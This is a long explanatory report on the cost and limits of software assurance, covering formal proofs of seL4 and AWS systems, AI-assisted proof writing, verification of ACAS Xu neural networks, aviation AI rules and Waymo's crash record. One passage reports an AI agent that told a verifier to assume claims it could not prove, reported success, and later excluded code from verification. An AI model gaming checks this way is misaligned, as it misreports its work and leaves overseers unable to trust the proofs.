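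Test results also go out of date when the software changes. A new version of Linux comes out about every nine weeks, or 1,500 hours. If one computer runs a version for all that time without failing, the rule of three supports only a claim of less than one failure per 500 hours. A million computers would support a claim a million times stronger, but only if their owners noticed and reported every failure, and by then there would be a new version to assess.

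### Who pays for assurance

Buyers of ordinary software seldom pay for near-perfection. A supplier can send out a fix later, and its customers bear most of the losses from any failure in the meantime. The organisations that did pay had to satisfy a regulator or stood to lose a great deal if the software failed.

Wide use can also justify the expense. AWS took about one person-year to write, prove and install fast versions of two widely used cryptographic algorithms, X25519 and Ed25519. In slides on the project, AWS (2024) called this "Worth it at scale". The same year of work would be hard to justify for a program with a few hundred users. de Moura (2026), who created the Lean proof checker, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the obstacle has always been cost.

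Price is only part of the problem. The proof of seL4 is free to use, but adoption has been slow because the kernel lacks much of what customers need. Donaldson adds that few engineers know the methods and universities give researchers little credit for building tools that work on real programming languages.

Weak demand and the need to repeat the work whenever software changes best explain why high assurance has stayed with small, stable systems. The Shuttle's software was nearly 50 times the size of seL4, so size alone did not rule out high assurance, but NASA had to pay for it every year and limit how much the software changed. Long specifications and interactions between a system's parts also make each round of assurance more expensive, but they explain less of the pattern.

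### Calculating the cost of a larger system

COCOMO, an older model for estimating software projects, has the form

E = a × (KLOC)ᵇ,

where E is effort in person-months and KLOC is thousands of lines of code. Barry Boehm derived a and b from records of past projects. In teaching slides, RIT, an American university, gives a = 3.6 and b = 1.20 for "embedded" software, the most demanding of three categories. For seL4's 8.7 thousand lines, this gives 48 person-months, or four person-years. That is the estimate for ordinary engineering that the seL4 team compared its own effort with.

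A system with 100 times as much code takes about 251 times the effort if effort grows with size to the power of 1.2, and 10,000 times the effort if it grows with the square of size. The table uses both rules to scale the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 up to a hypothetical system of 870,000 lines.

| Rule | Increase in effort | Person-years of proof |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 | 1,100 |
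| COCOMO exponent of 1.2 | 251 | 2,800 |
| Square of size | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Square of size, in 100 isolated parts | 100 | 1,100 |
| The same, plus a check of every pair of parts | 150 | 1,600 |

The first three answers differ by a factor of 100, and none of them is a forecast. COCOMO estimates the work of ordinary development, including tests but not proofs, and its estimates depend heavily on the kind of project. University of Waterloo's *Constructive Cost Model* gives 626 person-months for 200,000 lines in the easiest category, while the embedded formula gives about 2,080. In the later version in the *COCOMO Reference Manual*, users calculate the formula's exponent from five features of the project, such as how familiar the work is and how well the team cooperates.

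The square law is no safer to extrapolate, because it applies to statements, not lines of code. The amount of proof also depends on the method. Each line of code took about 23 lines of proof in seL4 but only four in AWS's authorization engine, where an automatic verifier did more of the proving.

Dividing the system into 100 parts the size of seL4 brings the total back to 1,100 person-years, if no part can affect another. But real parts communicate, and if checking each of the 4,950 pairs takes 1% of the work of proving one part, the total rises by half. It would rise much more if the parts shared data freely.

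A small verified component can enforce separation within a larger system. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) out of each other's data. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the system can reach customers' data only through this component, so engineers did not have to prove the rest correct to show that the data is safe. The proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

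The proof was still large, at around 260,000 lines in AWS's early announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and 330,000 in Amazon Science's later *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4, follows the same approach. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes its design as simple modules that people could verify one at a time.

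### Verified software in continual change

AWS's authorization engine is the best example of verified software that can still change. Services call it more than a billion times per second. By 2019, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter the result for some existing customer.

Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they replaced an existing authorization engine over four years. They worked out a specification from the old program and its documentation, then proved that the specification had 52 expected properties, such as that a rule denying access always overrides one allowing it. They wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it matched the specification, and built a translator to turn it into readable Java. Their effort split evenly among writing the specification, writing and proving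 the engine, building the translator, and testing.

The testing found mistakes that the proofs could not. The engineers ran both engines on real requests, starting with 0.1% of the samples, and compared the answers. In rare cases the answers differed because the specification had missed a detail of the old engine's behaviour. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests and was three times as fast. AWS put it into service in 2024, and the engineers have changed it since.

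By the rule of three, 10¹⁵ agreements support the claim that the engines disagree on fewer than three requests in 10¹⁵. At a billion requests per second, they could still disagree about once every four days. The proof covers every possible request, but it shows only agreement with the specification.

This engine keeps changing, unlike most high-assurance software, but it is still small, with fewer than 3,000 lines. Cedar also keeps changing, and AWS releases a new version only when its model, proofs and tests are up to date. *Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain* (2021) describes another project that took relatively little labor. Verifying the reference program for part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network took 16 person-months, including ten for specifications and proofs.

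Cryptographic libraries are better counterexamples on size. HACL* has 135,000 lines of generated code, and browsers and operating systems use code from verified libraries of this kind. But a cryptographic library is a collection of separate algorithms, most with a short published standard, so its developers can verify them one at a time. In that respect it is more like the 100 isolated parts in the table than like Linux.

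### AI and the price of a proof

AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. Donaldson, who had moved from formal verification to random testing because proof did not scale, says the change came with the best models of late 2025.

The xv6 project has the most detailed cost figures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, or about 45 cents per line of the kernel, plus the rent of some computers. If both worked full time for the 102 days, and their time is counted at the seL4 team's cost per person-year, the total was about $16 per line, compared with about $440 for seL4's correctness proof. The comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems differ, but those differences can't explain the whole gap.

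Re-proving also became quick. The researchers updated the proofs for a new version of xv6 26 times, and in the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of the agents' time and two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12 hours, because the code had gained a new check and the specification had to change too. These results weaken DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's argument, but most of the updates were small, so they do not show that AI could handle a change like the one that took the seL4 team a year.

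Other projects report similar savings. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that took about 96 hours with AI. Its author had earlier needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents chose what to specify and proved it with almost no human help. They proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

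*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a much larger collection of security software, with 77,700 lines written nearly entirely by AI agents. One encryption program took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer's version. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than doing the work by hand, but calls this single comparison only illustrative. Most of the proofs are weaker than seL4's. They show that the program will not crash from errors such as reading past the end of an array, but not that it computes the right answer.

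Results on standard benchmarks have improved quickly too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By July 2026, general-purpose coding agents were outperforming systems built specially for writing proofs, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

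The cost of a particular proof is still hard to predict. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tested AI models on designs of real systems. Giving the model Sol more time to reason roughly halved the number of requests it needed to prove one design, but only increased the cost of its attempts on another, which it never proved.

### Choosing what to prove

AI has also proved major theorems in mathematics with machine-checked proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians settled the statements of these theorems long ago, whereas software usually has no settled statement of what to prove. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) expected that once proofs were easy to produce, the main difficulty would be writing the right specification.

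In Philipp's project, an agent working on a program for secure remote login swapped two inputs to the formula that produces encryption keys. The verifier accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order of the inputs, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an existing program. When an agent could not prove some claims, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent later excluded parts of the code from verification instead.

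AI is also increasing the amount of code to check. Philipp notes that AI agents write code faster than people can review it, and *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, links the spread of AI-assisted coding to an increase in bugs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI-written code would increase demand for verification just as the price of verification fell, since he would rather have a proof than review the code himself. There are signs of this at large companies. Slides from Lean (2026) quote a Microsoft developer who works on a cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But cryptography has published standards to verify against. For most programs, somebody still has to decide what "correct" means, and AI can produce programs much faster than people can make those decisions.

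Donaldson's next project is to verify the software that runs large language models. He chose it partly because, unusually for a large system, it has a clean specification. A mathematical function determines the model's output from its weights (the numbers set by training) and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly, however much engineers optimise it for speed, but the proof would be just as valid for a model whose weights made it give dangerous advice.

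## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have also proved facts about how a trained network behaves, but only when the network was small and they could state the property in numbers. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked prototype ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. This is about as close as any learned system has come to the assurance engineers expect of ordinary software.

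### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

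The developers first calculated a large table of advisories from a mathematical model that weighed the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it. They made 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

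Most networks have no such table to imitate. Here the developers knew the right answer at every point in the table, but the network also gives answers between those points, where it could be wrong. Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if there had been no failures, the rule of three would support only the claim that the system fails in fewer than one in 500,000 encounters.

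### How Reluplex works

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex method can determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions.

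To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If no combination of on and off units allows a violation, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the chosen range, which testing could not show.

Take a network with one input, x, two hidden units and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose y must stay below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases to check.

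| h₁ | h₂ | Possible inputs | Output | Can y reach 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x above 0 | x, so at most 1 | No |
| Off | On | x below 0 | −x, so at most 1 | No |
| On | On | None | – | No |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 | No |

None of the four cases produces a violation, so the property holds. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex delays splitting the problem into cases. Suppose we ask whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, raises y to 0.5, and then raises h₁ to 0.5 to match. That requires x to be 0.5, which leaves h₂ at zero. These values are all consistent, so Reluplex has found an answer without considering separate cases. It splits on a unit only after several attempts to repair that unit's values have failed.

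Reluplex also calculates limits on each unit's sum. If the sum can't be negative anywhere in the chosen range, the unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, these limits often settled all the others.

Such shortcuts cannot be expected to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to confirm. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles consist of conditions such as "A or B or C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can represent that condition:

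1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up the results for n conditions, and the puzzle has a solution only if the total can reach n. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which no known method does. The networks people train may be much easier to verify than the worst case.

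### What the ten properties revealed

The table shows the results, with "clear" standing for "clear of conflict". The times cover only the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
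| 3. Never "clear" if the intruder is just ahead and approaching | 42 | Held | 8 |
| 4. Never "clear" if the intruder is just ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Held | 3 |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6. "Clear" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
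| 8. "Clear" or "weak left" if the separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. "Clear" for a distant intruder, in another network | 1 | Held | 6 |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may briefly rank "clear" last even though the intruder is far away.

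The violation of property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining is less targeted than correcting a line of code because it can change any of the weights, so all the proofs about that network have to be run again.

The proofs also have gaps. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that rounding errors never led to a wrong result. The ten properties concern the advice given at a single moment, so proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Showing that would require combining the proofs with a model of how both aircraft move.

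### Verification tools in 2026

Developers of newer tools compare them in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, including those on property 7, which Reluplex had been unable to settle. In 2017, the checks of property 1 that finished took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Better hardware probably accounts for some of the improvement.

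The tools found that a property held in 139 cases and was violated in 47, compared with 36 violations in 2017. The unfinished checks can explain at most five of the 11 additional violations. The rest must come from networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of certain tests. For example, they did not apply properties 3 and 4 to three networks for aircraft that had at least a minute before losing vertical separation, when "clear" may be reasonable advice.

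The best tools now use graphics processors to calculate limits for all the units at once, and they split the problem only where the limits are too loose. In the example with two units, neither h₁ nor h₂ can exceed 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper limit of 2 for y, which is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 lowers the limit to 1 in each half.

The main track had 3,373 questions about a wide range of networks, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

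| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for questions put to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded questions stay in the same class | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties above | 116 seconds |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same | 100 seconds |
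| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for one pixel up to all of them | 20 minutes on average |

Other questions were about whether a network's settings for a power grid kept voltages within limits, or whether a controller would keep a small aircraft stable. The 94% depends on the mix of questions. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 in a set about networks trained to resist small changes, which the organisers chose to include difficult cases.

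The verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its results. Rounding can change whether a property holds for inputs close to its boundary.

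### Why these methods do not reach language models

The largest language models have a trillion parameters or more. A trillion is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has and about 13 million times as many as the small image transformers have. The image transformers are the closer comparison because language models are also transformers. The benchmark's designers also made the image transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and a simpler version of one standard component. These small transformers classify about 60% of images correctly when choosing among ten categories.

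A network with few inputs can be easier to verify than its parameter count suggests. The competition included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and a tool can divide up the possible values of two inputs much more easily than those of thousands. Language models lack this advantage because they read thousands of words at a time.

The proofs for larger networks also cover much less. Property 6 applies to every intruder between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away within a wide range of directions and speeds. A typical proof about an image classifier covers one photograph and others almost identical to it. Proofs for 200 photographs give no guarantee about a new one.

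A faster verifier would help with all of this, but engineers would still have to give it a statement to prove. They can write "do not advise a left turn when the intruder is near on the left" as limits on five numbers and a comparison of five scores. Property 5 is stricter, because it requires the network to advise a strong right turn by giving "strong right" the lowest score. It applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with neither aircraft flying faster than 400 feet per second.

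There is no known way to state "be honest" as an exact property of a language model's inputs and outputs. No range of numbers picks out the situations in which the model should be honest. The words of an answer are not enough to determine whether it is honest, because that also depends on what is true and on what the model has learned. An exact statement would have to define both.

Of the competition's benchmarks, the classifier of chatbot questions was the most closely related to honesty. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so the benchmark's designers trained a small network to recognise when a user is asking this. A separate language model turned each question, and many rewordings of it, into lists of 30 numbers. Treating each list as a point in space, the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of one question.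 The tools then tried to prove that the classifier would label every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

This could be useful because, if the classifier recognised a question, ordinary code could send a fixed reply, and nobody would have to trust the chatbot to tell the truth. But a new rewording might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. The proof covers only points in a box, so linking it to honesty still takes testing and judgement.

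### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators have a related problem, because DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code. The FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that traditional design assurance is not enough for learned systems. In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) explains that requirements may not fully describe what a learned system does, and that its behaviour cannot be separated from its training data. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose the data, what conditions the system is meant for, and how operators will monitor it in service.

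EASA divides uses of AI into levels. At Level 0, AI processes information that is not linked to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention at the time. An ACAS Xu network that advised a remote pilot would probably be Level 1. If the aircraft turned automatically, the network would be Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely someone supervised it.

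These levels are not a list of permitted uses. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and a proposed new edition in June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) wrote in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September. EASA is most permissive where people do not have to rely on the AI. For example, a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output.

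The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety in aircraft has seven guiding principles, one of which is to work within existing civil aviation processes, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The American research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) names collision avoidance as a promising use but notes that it is still unclear how to certify it. Another American study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, proposes an argument a manufacturer might use to show that a neural network is safe enough for Level A, the strictest level for airliner software.

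Both regulators could eventually draw on a joint standard from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. Their committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but the standard does not appear to have come out by early December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a further document, due in mid-2027, on aspects of reinforcement learning that the standard omits. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

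## Driverless cars and failure rates measured on the road

Nobody has proved the kind of facts about a driverless car that researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks. A car has to recognise cyclists, roadworks and police hand signals using cameras and other sensors, and its developers use trained neural networks for much of this, alongside conventional code. The evidence that such cars are safe comes mostly from driving them, and most of it comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

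### The miles needed to match human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

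A reliability researcher replied in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that developers also have evidence of safety from before the cars are driven on the road, but that strong claims are still hard to prove.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The total three months earlier was about 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody could collect so many miles before putting the cars into service.

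The mileage does not yet establish the fatality rate. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles, killing a person in one of the other vehicles. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to 578 million, regardless of who was at fault. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo has changed its software many times. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

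### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table covers the 271.3 million miles Waymo drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the confidence intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
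|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The top row is the least certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and some reports do not arrive before publication. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

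The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. It had 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Rear-end collisions were only 48% lower, at 88 compared with 169, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This may be because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

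Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Waymo summarised the results as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The percentages have hardly changed since then, although the mileage has grown nearly fivefold.

Waymo has a stake in these results, and its own staff chose the methods. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The human benchmark involves more judgement. It uses police records and traffic data from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The benchmark varies greatly by location, from 1.95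 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

People also do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison does not use this correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the dispute over unreported crashes affects the size of the benefit more than whether there is one.

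Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has enough mileage data to make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

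Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Hawkins noted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The Swiss Re study comes closest to outside confirmation, but Waymo took part in it.

### How Waymo limited its service and widened it

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's automation scale. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. If something fails, the car must be able to stop safely by itself. When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, who gives information or advice. Waymo also restricts driving in some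 weather, and none of the five cities in its crash data gets much snow.

Waymo widened these limits over several years. In 2018 it received California's first permit to test cars without a driver, and Hawkins (2018) reported that it would test them only in Mountain View, where it was based, and four neighbouring towns. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It had driven on California freeways for years before offering public rides on them in November 2025. A year later, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported freeway service in five of 13 operating areas.

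California requires companies to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service. The state's new rules require 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure suggest a rate below one failure in about 17,000 miles. That distance is far too short to rule out rare dangers, so the stages protect people only if someone keeps monitoring the cars afterwards and can tighten the limits on their operation again.

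This happened twice on the freeways in 2026. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, and the company kept its fleet off freeways while it looked for the cause. A recall report published by NHTSA (2026) shows that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

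California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling the service an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then restricted freeway driving elsewhere too (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had recorded 11 incidents in closed lanes since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and kept them off freeways while it worked on a solution. A second recall of the whole fleet concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

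Waymo responded similarly when it found that its software might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it developed a repair, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps, according to a notice from NHTSA (2026). Driverless cars therefore meet the conditions for a usable operating envelope fairly well when Waymo can describe the danger as a type of road or weather. A temporary lane closure is harder to handle this way, because the car has to detect it on the spot.

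### The school-bus failures

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving past them. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the school bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature had been harmless until another part of the software changed, much like the software delay that caused the first Shuttle launch to be postponed.

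Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November, before Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Education Week (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times.

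One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and the software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Remote help was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but here a worker's mistake restarted a car that the software had correctly stopped. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

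In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry has not reached a conclusion.

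None of this appears in the crash statistics. For Austin, they show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and no serious ones. An illegal pass that hits nobody does not count as a crash, and even a pass that hit someone would barely change the average. If, for example, Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passed one bus in 20, and injured a child in one of every thousand such passes, they would injure one child every 200 million miles. At Waymo's measured rate, they would have about 134 other injury crashes over that distance.

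The average also doesn't show how similar the failures are. More than 3,000 Waymos had the same software, so they could all make the same mistake around school buses. If one human driver ignores school buses, police can take away that driver's licence, and other drivers are unaffected.

### The Cruise accident of 2023

The car in Austin was safe while it stood still and became dangerous when it moved again. The same thing happened, with much worse results, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and then stopped.

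The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It was designed to pull over and clear the lane after a side collision, so the car drove forward with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit or may block an ambulance. Waymo's cars caused trouble when they stopped at intersections during a power cut. A stopped train is safer than a stopped car because the signalling keeps other trains away from it. A car has to choose between staying and moving, and it needs accurate information about what is around and underneath it to choose correctly. That information may be missing or wrong just after a failure.

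California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise lost its permits to offer a service and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What gradual deployment made possible

Waymo's record is good evidence that a system built largely on learned components can have a low failure rate without a proof. The record reflects the whole service, including its conventional code, its remote workers and the roads it avoids. The failure rate is also still far above aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, including those that other drivers caused, is about one every 3.6 million hours.

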